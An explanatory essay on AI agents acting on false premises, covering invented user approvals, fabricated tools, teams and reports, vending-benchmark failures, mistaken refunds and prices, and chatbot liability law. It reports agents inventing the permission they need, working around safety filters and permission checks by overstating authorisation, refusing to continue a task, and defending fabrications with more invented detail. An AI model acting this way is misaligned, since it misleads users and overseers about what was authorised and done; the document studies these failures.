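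This makes it unlikely that the fault lies only in Claude Code. Going back to Opus 4.7, a popular remedy, also has limited value. Users who saw Opus 4.8 invent tool results reported that it helped, but Young and the Cursor user both saw invented user messages with 4.7.

### How models judge who is speaking

Laboratory work on other models suggests why an agent might treat instructions it wrote itself as the user's. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that estimate, from a model's internal activity, what source the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages inside different markers, so that only the markers distinguished one source from another. In a conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b, the style of the text nevertheless outweighed its label. The probes identified the model's reasoning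 as reasoning with a probability of 85% with the markers in place, 83% without any markers, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's.

Ye and colleagues found the same with user-style text inside a tool's result. If this also holds for user-style text inside the model's own turn, the model would treat "Please deploy" as Dwyer's instruction because it sounds like one, even with every marker in the right place.

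In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 25 open-weight models the same text, changing only its label, and asked who had written it. Only seven identified the messages labelled as their own. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for messages labelled as its own and at most 0.07 for the others. When the researchers altered the internal signal that marks a message as the model's own, the models they edited stopped saying they had written it. The opposite edit made them say they had written the user's messages.

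The two results are compatible, and gpt-oss-20b appears in both. It can use the label when nothing else distinguishes the speakers, but a strong difference in style can override the label. Li and colleagues also found that the confusion affects what models do. In a number-guessing game where the writer of a message chose the number, the same edits changed which role a model played, even though nobody had asked it who wrote the message. These experiments didn't test Claude, so they support a fault in the model as an explanation for Dwyer's case but don't prove that the same fault caused it.

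A complete record of the model's input and output would give better evidence of where the invented sentence came from than screenshots, which show only how the interface displayed a message. If the sentence first appears in the model's output, the model wrote it. If the next request then places it in the user's turn, the harness has also mislabelled it. If it first appears in the input, the harness or some other software put it there. Engineers could also replay the same stream many times, with and without the background notices, and count the invented replies.

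Such records matter because people can easily mistake a fault in the harness for a fault in the model. In a separate case, Anthropic traced complaints about forgetfulness and odd tool choices to a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Several human and automated code reviews had failed to catch the bug.

### Does the model invent the permission it needs?

Another commenter on Young's post raised the more worrying possibility that a model which has learned both to obey its user and to finish tasks by whatever means score well could remove the conflict between the two by inventing a user who says that it may skip a test. This is conjecture. Many of the known invented messages grant permission to publish, to commit or to remove a machine, but the model may produce a "yes" simply because it is a likely answer to "Shall I commit this?" The flight search fits the idea less well, unless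 the invented message served as permission to give up.

The nearest official evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to complete the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Overstating a real permission is different from inventing a message, and Anthropic also found the model less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs. A direct test would give an agent the same task with and without a required approval. If the conjecture is right, the agent should invent messages more often when it needs the approval to finish the task.

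This problem matters to a shop whichever explanation is right. Many businesses would let an agent propose a refund and have an employee approve it, so that a person can catch a promise nobody made. But if the approval is a message in the conversation, the agent can write that message too. It invents the 30% promise, asks about the $72, and then writes the employee's "yes, go ahead". A manager who reads the conversation later sees a question, an approval and a payment in the right order. Asking the agent who gave the approval won't help much, as Dwyer found. The shop needs an approval from outside the text the model can write, such as a button that works only from the employee's account.

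## Why the wrong action follows sensibly from the false premise

If the furniture shop had really promised the chair customer 30% back, its agent would have handled the refund well. The agent reasoned that the shop had promised this customer 30% back on a $240 chair and keeps its promises, so it owed the customer $72. This argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. But nobody made the promise, so the argument gives the shop no reason to pay.

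An employee who checks this reasoning line by line will find nothing wrong with the percentage, the price or the policy. She will find the error only if she asks how the agent knows about the promise, and it is easy to forget to ask when the calculation is tidy.

The customer's message encourages the mistake. "Following up about my scratched chair" takes for granted that there is something to follow up. Linguists call such a claim a presupposition, and *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. A listener who did not know about a presupposed fact normally accepts it and carries on, as long as nobody objects. When an agent works alone, a tool result may be the only thing that can correct it, and it gets that result only if it calls the tool. The chair shop's agent also assumed more than the message implied, since a customer can follow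 up on a complaint without anyone having promised money.

### Two factors

The chance that an agent pays a refund because of an imaginary promise is a product:

P(wrong refund) = P(false premise) × P(refund | false premise)

The first factor is how often the agent relies on a promise that nobody made. The second is how often it makes a payment when it relies on such a promise.

Suppose 1,000 customers write to follow up on damaged furniture, and the agent wrongly recalls that 20 of them were promised refunds. The shop requires staff to honour promises, but this agent is careless about the rule and pays only 12 of the 20. The shop replaces it with an agent that misremembers as often as the first but follows the rule 95% of the time, so it pays 19. Because the new agent follows the rule more reliably, mistaken refunds rise from $864 to $1,368.

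A better model might also misremember less. If the new agent recalled only 10 false promises, it would pay nine or ten of them, and the shop would be better off. The evidence on whether better reasoning makes false memories less frequent is mixed.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found that training can make a model more likely to invent tools it doesn't have. Models were asked questions that required a tool, such as the current time in a named village, but weren't given one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, invented a tool or its output 34.8% of the time. After reinforcement learning that taught it to reason before using tools, its score on the kind of task it had trained for doubled, but its rate of invention rose to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised the rate only to 41.4%. The model's ability to follow instructions hardly changed, so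 a developer who tested only instruction-following and tool use would have seen an improvement. Training on school mathematics, without tools, also made the model invent more.

These were small models, and the effect varies widely. Turning on reasoning mode in the larger Qwen3-32B raised its hallucination rate only from 5.1% to 8.8%. An invented clock tool is also quite different from an invented promise.

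More reasoning helped in other tests. Zhao and colleagues had a user ask an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", or make a similar request in another domain. The search returned one matching record and a count showing that there were two. Across 36 older agents, the agent acted on the visible record in 54% of runs. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in under 10% of runs. At high reasoning effort, it opened that record in over 90% and acted in fewer than 5%. It still acted almost every time when only one record matched, so it had not become generally less likely to act. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second record and never acted.

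The same three models acted in 93% to 100% of runs when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another. More reasoning would not have prevented this. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing the agent can read shows whether there is one record or two, it must act equally often in both cases until it asks somebody. More reasoning seems to help mainly when it leads the agent to look at something new, and an agent that is sure of a promise has no cue, such as a count of two matches, to prompt it to look.

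### An empty search

The chair shop's agent had some reason to suspect that the customer had been promised a refund. If 70% of the customers who write such a message have been promised one, an agent that has read only the message should put the chance of a promise at 70%.

Now suppose the agent can search the shop's message log. The search finds 99% of real promises and never reports a false one. This time it finds nothing. There are two ways that could happen:

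- The shop made a promise and the search missed it: 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007
- The shop made no promise: 0.30 × 1 = 0.300

By Bayes' rule, the chance that there was a promise is now

0.007 / (0.007 + 0.300) = 0.007 / 0.307 ≈ 2.3%

Of 1,000 such customers, 700 have a real promise, and the search finds it for 693 of them. It finds nothing for the other 307, only seven of whom were promised anything.

The agent's 70% estimate that the promise was real was reasonable, but it should have searched before paying, because a search would have moved the estimate to either 100% or 2.3%. We assumed earlier that the shop gains $24 of goodwill by honouring a real promise and loses $72 by honouring an imaginary one. On those assumptions, paying everyone at 70% loses the shop an average of $4.80 a message (0.7 × 24 − 0.3 × 72). Searching first and paying only the promises it finds gains an average of $16.63.

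The result depends heavily on the quality of the search. If staff make many promises by phone and the log contains only 60% of all promises, an empty search leaves the chance at 0.28/0.58, or about 48%. If the agent searches under the wrong account, the chance stays at 70%. An agent therefore needs to know what its search covers, and sometimes it makes sense to ask next.

Zhao and colleagues would let an agent act if its evidence settles every claim behind the action, if the user has answered a question about any doubtful claim, or if the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The chair refund does not meet the last condition. The agent's note did describe the money as the refund agreed earlier, but it expressed no doubt and went to the customer, who gains from the mistake, rather than the user.

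A search can also go wrong because the agent is trying to confirm a promise. It may look for messages about scratches and discounts and find another customer's. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes that agents look for evidence against an action instead. Before acting, the agent lists specific ways its claim could be wrong and tests them. In the chair case, it might work out what the log would look like if nobody had promised anything, then check whether the log matches. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the method improved results by 12.7 percentage points over the same agent without verification.

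### Goods that should have arrived

Agents can also reach a false premise by an inference that is usually right. The Vending-Bench agents, for example, assumed goods had arrived because the delivery date had come. People often make the same inference, and it mostly does no harm because they notice when the parcel isn't there.

The agents also had a chance to notice the mistake. A second model, the sub-agent, did the physical work. When the main agent told it to stock the machine, it reported that the items were not in the inventory. The agents should have taken this as evidence that the delivery had not happened. Instead, they assumed it had and looked for another explanation of the error.

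The most extreme case was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. Unable to stock anything, the model came to believe that ten days without sales would end the business, when the actual rule was ten days without paying the daily fee. It searched for a support team, which did not exist, and then emailed a formal notice that the business was closing. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee. Because the model believed the business was closed, it considered the charge unauthorised and reported it to the FBI as an automated financial crime. When the harness prompted it to continue its mission, it refused on the grounds that the business was dead. By then, its own tally listed $24 stolen and $476 still at risk.

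A business that really had closed would be right to dispute a continuing charge, although reporting it to the FBI is absurd. Two of the false premises were ordinary misreadings, one of a delivery date and the other of a rule. The agent created the third itself. Its email had not closed the business, but in later messages it cited an official termination date of 15 February 2025 as though someone had registered it.

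Backlund and Petersson describe another run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not understood how to stock the machine. It blamed the poor sales on the machine's location and began researching permits for a new spot. In a different run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance.

Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash had declared its business a failure and stopped doing useful work. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed that an email from someone else, which it had already seen, was dated after its failed attempt to restock. From this it worked out that the products had since arrived, had them stocked and made some sales.

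### Longer memories and newer shops

Backlund and Petersson tested whether long input caused these collapses. They gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. But growing input alone did not explain the timing of the failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, on average, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before.

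This is good evidence that growing input was not the whole cause. Memory loss could still have contributed, because the agent starts to lose old messages once its memory is full, and a collapse weeks later could result from one of those losses. The delivery mistake can probably be explained without either growing input or memory loss. Deliveries took a few days and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory took about 51 days to fill, so the agent could normally still read the confirmation email.

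These results describe models from early 2025, when every model tested eventually stopped selling, on average. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a competitive version in August 2026. The problems that made the news were also different, such as GPT-5.6 Sol suggesting a minimum price to its rivals and soon selling below it.

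Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the version without competitors, so there is room for improvement. Still, a model that ends the year with $11,182 has evidently stayed in business through many deliveries, though its balance does not show how often it misread one and recovered. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes more generally that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

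### The agent's own words as evidence

When the chair shop's agent writes "we promised you 30% back", that sentence becomes part of its context. The agent had not looked at the log and would have written the same sentence whether or not the promise was real, so the sentence is no evidence of a promise and should not change the 70%. In practice, though, models often treat what they have already written as a reason to believe it.

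Zhang, Press and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that the models could not answer in a single step. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) When asked in a fresh conversation whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly said no. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false supporting claims when shown them separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. The models could recognise these claims as false but had still produced them to support an answer they had already given.

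Those models usually committed to an answer with their first word. Asking them to think step by step made them far more accurate, but an early error in their reasoning could still lead to more.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how an earlier answer influences a later one. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or hidden, sometimes adding advice from another (fictitious) model. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer, and its confidence rose well above what Bayes' rule would justify, although it had received no new information.

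The same model overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence about two and a half times as far as it should have. An agent that has made a false claim may therefore cling to it or drop it too readily when someone objects, and neither response depends on whether the claim is true.

A model is less likely to stick to an earlier answer when it can easily see that the answer is wrong. In a further test, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. An agent cannot check a promise just by looking at it, the way it can check whether a number is even.

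Errors also accumulate over many turns. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total by looking up one number each turn and adding it. They rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more new ones the model made, and this happened with larger models too. The effect depends on the task, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models from the same family could keep a written counter that only went up by one.

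Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to their old answers. This is the best reason to think the problem may fade as reasoning models replace others, but the result may not apply to promises. A model adding numbers has the list in front of it and can work out the next step from scratch, while an agent that reconsiders the chair without opening the log has only the customer's message and its own earlier claim.

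Later results also suggest that reasoning only partly prevents these errors. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the histories of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On problems about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own. All three models got worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was allowed a limited amount of reasoning. In smaller models, the effect grew as the researchers repeated the mistake.

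Notes can carry an error beyond one conversation. When an agent writes "customer was promised 30%" in its notes, it leaves out that this was a guess. Claudius's notes similarly recorded a meeting with security that never took place. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) argues that current agent systems lack a way to check what an agent believes before it acts, so unsupported reasoning gets stored in memory. But a false note does harm only if the agent reads it again. In Vending-Bench, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never retrieved them.

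An agent has trouble finding such errors by itself. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models that review their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and can make it worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which self-review is especially bad at catching. If that is right, a stronger agent would get the $72 right every time without checking the promise.

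### More detail under questioning

In three transcripts from the Andon Labs safety report, people asked an agent about the invented Amazon tool, pricing team and inspection report as if they existed. In the published part of these conversations, Backlund asked how the agent was interacting with Amazon, and Petersson asked who was on its team and, in the third case, whether it had found the document yet. Andon Labs shortened some of its transcripts, so earlier messages may have introduced these premises.

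The agent with the purchasing tool first gave a general description of a script that logged in to the company's Amazon account. Backlund asked for more, without yet voicing any doubt, and the agent named the software the script used, described where it kept the login details and listed four steps.

The agent's later claim that the script ran on a server hidden from Slack did the most to protect the invented tool from doubt. An empty search lowers the chance of a promise from 70% to 2.3% only because a real promise would normally show up. If the agent can explain why it would not show up, the empty search no longer counts as evidence against it. Backlund doubted the tool because he did not see it, but the agent's explanation made that what one would expect if the tool existed. The agent ended its reply to his shutdown threat by asking someone with a company card to click the button for a $299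 Apple Watch.

In the pricing case, the agent first listed the team's roles and said that at least two team members reviewed every price change and that the company regularly audited the process. When Petersson asked for names, the model reasoned about what to call the team members and did not reconsider whether the team existed. Once it had assumed the team was real, giving its members names was reasonable. The agent gave four names and then repeated the two-person rule, this time as a description of how those four people worked.

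In the inspection report case, by contrast, the model wrote in its reasoning that it could assume the report existed, and that it could not guarantee the report's link was real but that this was fine. Its reply mentions minor wear on the cabinet hinges, since repaired, and gives 30 August as the date of the next inspection. This is hard to describe as a sensible step from a premise the model had mistaken for fact, because the model had just written that it lacked the document. But a colleague who put 30 August in the calendar would be acting sensibly on a false premise, and so would another agent that later relied on the message.

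### Pleasing the customer

Andon Labs favours a simpler explanation that would cover all three cases, which is that the agents were trying to please the customer. Its agents did try hard to please. One running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" and offered a customer $50 of credit for $1. Another customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but when the customer told it to do the maths correctly, it said it had misunderstood and agreed to $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000.

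The agent knew what it had offered and what the customer was asking for, and it gave in, so no false memory was involved. A tendency to please customers fully explains this case. It also best explains the inspection report, where the model's reasoning includes the user's persistence as a reason to comply.

A tendency to please people does not explain the vending agents, which had nobody to please when they assumed that a delivery had arrived. Nor does it explain Claudius's quarrel over Sarah, where pleasing the Andon Labs employee would have meant agreeing. It only partly explains the purchasing tool. The agent may have invented the tool to sound helpful, but an agent that was only trying to please would have backed down when Backlund said he didn't believe it. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers explains the later replies better, although deliberate deception would explain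 them too. The pricing team fits both tendencies, since the agent could have invented the team to reassure Petersson and then supplied names to stay consistent.

Experiments find that models tend both to stay consistent with their own earlier answers and to defer to users. Nam and colleagues asked models for their position on controversial claims, then showed them the opposite view. The models switched sides in 28% of responses when the view appeared as their own earlier answer and in 18% when it came from the user. In the coding tests, the user had more influence than the model's earlier answers. A user's wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 45%, compared with 36% for the model's own earlier mistakes.

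Agents do not always go along with what users tell them. In one set of tasks, Zhao and colleagues had users ask agents to do things like delete a folder that contained one item. Agents went ahead in 67% of runs when the user said nothing about the contents, but in only 28% when the user said the folder was empty. The false statement seems to have given them something to check. But when users claimed that only one reservation matched and the search had counted two, the claim raised the rate at which agents acted from 65% to 78%.

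The chair refund fits both explanations, because a shop could plausibly have promised $72 and a customer would welcome it. A larger sample of false memories could help distinguish them. If agents invent promises to please, their false memories should nearly always favour the customer, but if they fill gaps with whatever is likely, they should also falsely recall refunds already paid and deadlines the customer has missed. A shop could test for consistency by removing the agent's claim from the history and asking again, as Zhang, Press and colleagues did with prime numbers.

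The answer affects what a shop should do. Andon Labs found that reminding its agents of their profit goal helped them resist exploitative requests. Such a reminder might have prevented the Happy Hour credits, but the chair shop's agent would not learn from it what the shop had promised.

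## How a false premise becomes a purchase, a price or a refund

An imaginary promise costs the chair shop money only if its agent acts on it. To pay the $72, the agent has to turn "we promised this customer 30% back" into a tool call with a fixed set of fields. The shop's software can check most of those fields, but not whether anyone made the promise.

### From a sentence to a payment

Suppose the refund tool takes five fields, and the agent fills them in like this:

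- customer: the account number of the person who wrote
- order: the number of the chair order
- amount: 72.00
- currency: US dollars
- reason: "30% refund promised for scratch"

The agent copied the correct account and order numbers from the shop's database. It calculated the amount by multiplying a real price by a made-up percentage. The false premise itself appears only in the reason field.

The refund software first checks that the account number has the right number of digits, the amount is positive, and the reason isn't blank. It then looks up the order, confirms that the order belongs to this customer and cost at least $72, and confirms that the agent may issue refunds of up to, say, $100. Every check passes, so the shop's payment company sends $72 to the card that paid for the chair.

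The amount check would have accepted any sum from one cent to $100, so it would also have let an agent that wrongly recalled a 20% offer pay out $48. The software can reject an invented order number by comparing it with its list of orders, but it can't check an invented offer this way because it has no record of what was promised.

A discount code has to match something in the shop's software before it can change a price, but an agent's reason for a refund doesn't. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, discusses a social media post from February 2026 about a small British business. A customer spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer a discount and keep raising it, until the chatbot produced a code for 80% off. The checkout rejected the code, but the customer placed an order of more than £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the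 order and returned the deposit. This isn't a case of false memory, because the customer had pushed for the discount.

Replacing the free-text reason with a menu would not help much. The agent would choose "item damaged", which is true, and the payment record would show an ordinary refund for a scratched chair, without mentioning the supposed promise. Free text preserves the false premise, but also adds it to the order history, which the shop treats as authoritative. The next employee or agent to open the order will read that the shop promised 30% back.

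A false premise can also do harm by preventing a tool call. If an agent wrongly recalls having already paid a refund, it may not request one, and the refund software then has nothing to check. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a similar case involving Daniel Fisk Bennett, a video maker who needed to change the name on his Facebook page. In April 2026, after he had sent dozens of messages, Facebook's support agent told him it was passing his request to a person and gave him a case number. When Bennett asked whether it had deliberately misled him, the agent admitted that it had made up the number and had never created a ticket, so no person was going to reply. His question suggested the answer, so the admission doesn't establish why the agent made up the number.

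### Four kinds of effect

How much a false premise costs depends on what the agent does with it.

| Effect | Who loses at first | How easily someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted price | The customer if it is too high, the business if it is too low and the business honours it | Easily, until the customer relies on it |
| Changed price or discount code | The business, on every sale at the wrong price | Easily for future sales, with difficulty for completed ones |
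| Refund or credit | The business | With difficulty once money reaches the customer, easily for store credit that nobody has spent |
| Order or payment instruction | Whoever's account pays | Easily before the seller ships, after that only with the recipient's help |

An agent can quote a price without calling a tool, so a business that controls only its agent's tools can't control what prices the agent quotes. A wrong quote is usually easy to correct, but the business has to find out about it first.

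A changed price affects people who never spoke to the agent. Suppose the chair shop's agent wrongly recalls that the owner agreed to a 30% sale and lowers the listed price from $240 to $168. If 15 chairs sell before anyone notices, the shop has given up $1,080, compared with $72 for the mistaken refund. It can restore the price in seconds, but it could recover the difference only by canceling orders that customers placed in good faith.

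In many countries, a shop can in principle reclaim money it paid by mistake, but few would pursue a customer for $72, especially after telling them the refund had been agreed. Orders and payments vary most in how easily they can be reversed. A wholesaler may cancel an order the same afternoon, but a bank transfer may be impossible to recover. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) lists a wire transfer that the recipient refuses to return among the feared consequences of giving agents more autonomy.

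### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026, Matt Smith of the investment firm Rebellionaire received 72 eggs that he said he had not put on his shopping list. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes screenshots Smith posted of his conversation with the AI agent that had filled his online cart. The agent wrote that it had added four cartons of 18 eggs, but it had no good explanation and could find no note about why it had chosen four.

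The agent then suggested it had misread the line for eggs in Smith's photo of the list. Smith replied that the list had no such line, and the agent conceded that it had added eggs for no reason.

The agent's suggestion was hallucinated context, because it treated a nonexistent line on the list as real. It is harder to tell whether a false premise also caused the order. The agent may have misread another item as eggs, carried eggs over from an earlier shop, or simply added something people often buy. Smith blamed a hallucination, which could cover all of these. A log of the agent's steps might narrow down the cause.

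The story rests on one user's account, and Landymore names neither the agent nor the shop. But the shop's software would have found nothing wrong with the order, since the eggs were a real product, four is a valid quantity, and plenty of households and small cafés might want 72 eggs.

The agent also referred to "the cart you checked out". If that is right, Smith approved the purchase himself and didn't notice the eggs. This is an easy mistake when someone else has filled the cart, since a person checking it against a list tends to look for missing items. His approval would also make it harder to blame the agent alone, although the agent chose the goods.

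### A price the company misprinted

In July 2026, an agent for the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap confirmed a wrong price that came from a real email. The email misprinted the new price of a bamboo toilet paper subscription as $69.50 for 24 rolls instead of 48. The customer had been paying $66 for 48 rolls, so the actual increase was from $1.38 to $1.45 per roll, or about 5%. At the misprinted price, each roll would have cost $2.90, more than double the old price.

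When the customer questioned this, the agent apologised for the unclear message but repeated the error. Mitchell reports that after learning of the error, the company shut the agent down and sent the customer a correction. There is no report that the customer paid the wrong price.

This is a borderline case of hallucinated context. If the email was the only information the agent had about the new price, its answer was consistent with its context. But the price of $69.50 for 24 rolls was a typo. The agent assumed the company had decided on it and confirmed it to someone who had written in because it looked wrong.

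Co-founder Simon Griffiths had told subscribers that prices would rise by "a few dollars", but at the misprinted price, 48 rolls would have cost $139, which is $73 more than before. A support worker who had seen both emails would probably have noticed the contradiction. The company said it had found and fixed the cause, but the published accounts do not identify it, so it is unclear whether the agent had access to the other email or to a current price list.

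The agent seems to have taken a company email as reliable, as many employees would, and not looked further. CXM instead attributes the failure to a tendency to agree with people rather than admit uncertainty. That explanation fits poorly because the customer was hoping to hear that the price was a mistake, and an agent that was only trying to agree would have said so.

Checking further helps only if the agent has access to current information. After the agent of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths gave customers wrong prices, the University of Sydney (2026) pointed out that a language model doesn't have today's prices unless someone connects it to a live database. Even a live database would not have helped Who Gives A Crap's customer if it had contained the same typo.

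### Invented policies

An agent can also invent a rule. In April 2025, customers of the coding tool Cursor were being logged out when they switched devices. A support email signed "Sam" told them that this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI bot, and the policy did not exist. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. Goldman reports that some users had already said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

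The bot explained a real fault by inventing a company policy, much as the chair shop's agent explained a real complaint by inventing a promise. But a policy applies to everyone, so the same false answer can reach many customers, who may talk to each other and expose it. A false promise to one person is less likely to be discovered this way. A business can check an invented policy against its published terms, but it has to search the customer's messages to check an invented promise.

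### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known legal case on who pays for such errors is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a policy that a chatbot invented. On 11 November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

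Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction six days after the first conversation. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also found that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another, or to check the chatbot's answer elsewhere.

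Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not supply them.

The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. The damages were meant to be the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, including tax. The itemised amounts in the decision give a difference of $670.88. Two $10 addition errors, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in a reduced fare, seem to have left the award $20 short.

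The decision doesn't establish that the case involved AI hallucination, though commentators often present it that way. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The answer could have come from an outdated script. The source of the error made no difference to the tribunal, because a company has to take reasonable care over what it tells customers, whether on a fixed page or through a chatbot.

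The requirement of reliance limits how far the ruling applies to the chair shop. Suppose the agent had written to the customer that the shop promised 30% back, but the shop had not paid it. The customer bought the chair before reading that message, so the message did not cause the purchase. A claim like Moffatt's would be stronger if the customer had kept the scratched chair because of the message and missed the return deadline. Even without reliance, the customer might have a claim under another area of law, such as contract.

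### What courts and regulators have added

The tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts, but commentators still treat *Moffatt* as the main authority. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) dates companies' legal exposure for chatbot errors from that ruling.

Hinojosa argues that American courts could reach similar results through apparent authority. This depends on what an employer has led customers to believe its employee may do, so a shop may have to honour a discount that its assistant had no permission to give. Hinojosa would apply this to chatbots because a business presents them as its official customer service, and customers can't see the limits the business has set. The main objection is that liability will discourage companies from trying new technology. Hinojosa replies that it will encourage them to make their chatbots more accurate, and that customers shouldn't have to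 pay for companies' savings.

The strength of this argument depends on how reasonable the customer's belief was. A customer who receives an unprompted email about a 30% refund has good reason to believe it. Hinojosa acknowledges that the customer who spent an hour talking a chatbot up to 80% has much less reason to believe the offer. It is also unclear how well the law of agency fits software. The law firm Bristows notes that an AI agent has no legal personality of its own, and that British guidance leaves open whether it counts as an agent in the legal sense.

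In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. A business that breaches consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. In its example of an agent that handles refunds, the CMA wants someone with suitable experience to review conversations regularly and check that decisions reflect the customer's request, the time limits and the amount due.

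The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) examined whether existing law could protect consumers as AI spreads. It found the law largely fit for purpose, according to MinterEllison's *Contentious AI*.

These rules protect customers, so they matter most when a false premise leads an agent to deny someone money they are legally owed. Consumer law gives little help to a shop whose agent pays $72 too much. The shop will normally bear the loss unless its contract with its software supplier covers such mistakes.

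### When a consumer's own agent errs

The chatbot in *Moffatt* belonged to the airline. Liability is less settled when the agent works for the customer, as Smith's did. The seller may have done nothing wrong, since it received an order for eggs and delivered them. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes liability for harm that agents cause to consumers as a wide-open question, and Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) calls the legal protections murky.

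*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a person asks an agent to convert $10,000 from US to Canadian dollars. The agent misreads the details, places an unauthorised bet with borrowed money, and loses everything. The researchers whose work Lichtenberg reports argue that nobody currently has to pay the person back. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that providers, regulators and independent researchers agree that customers bear any losses from agents trading on their brokerage accounts.

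Banks and card companies often have to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, such as those made with a stolen card. Someone who gave an agent a card and permission to shop may struggle to show that a purchase was unauthorised, even if the agent bought the wrong thing. The customer could instead claim against the company that provides the agent, but would have to deal with its terms of service and prove what went wrong. For British shoppers, CMS's *AI shopping agents* describes the application of consumer law as uncertain and untested.

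The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October by the CMA and the British regulators for finance, data protection and communications, sets out how existing law applies to these personal agents. In a letter of 16 November, the DRCF (2026) told ministers what the regulators expect of firms that sell them. Two weeks later, the Financial Conduct Authority called for clear limits on what agents can do and gave firms examples of good and poor practice (reported in O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

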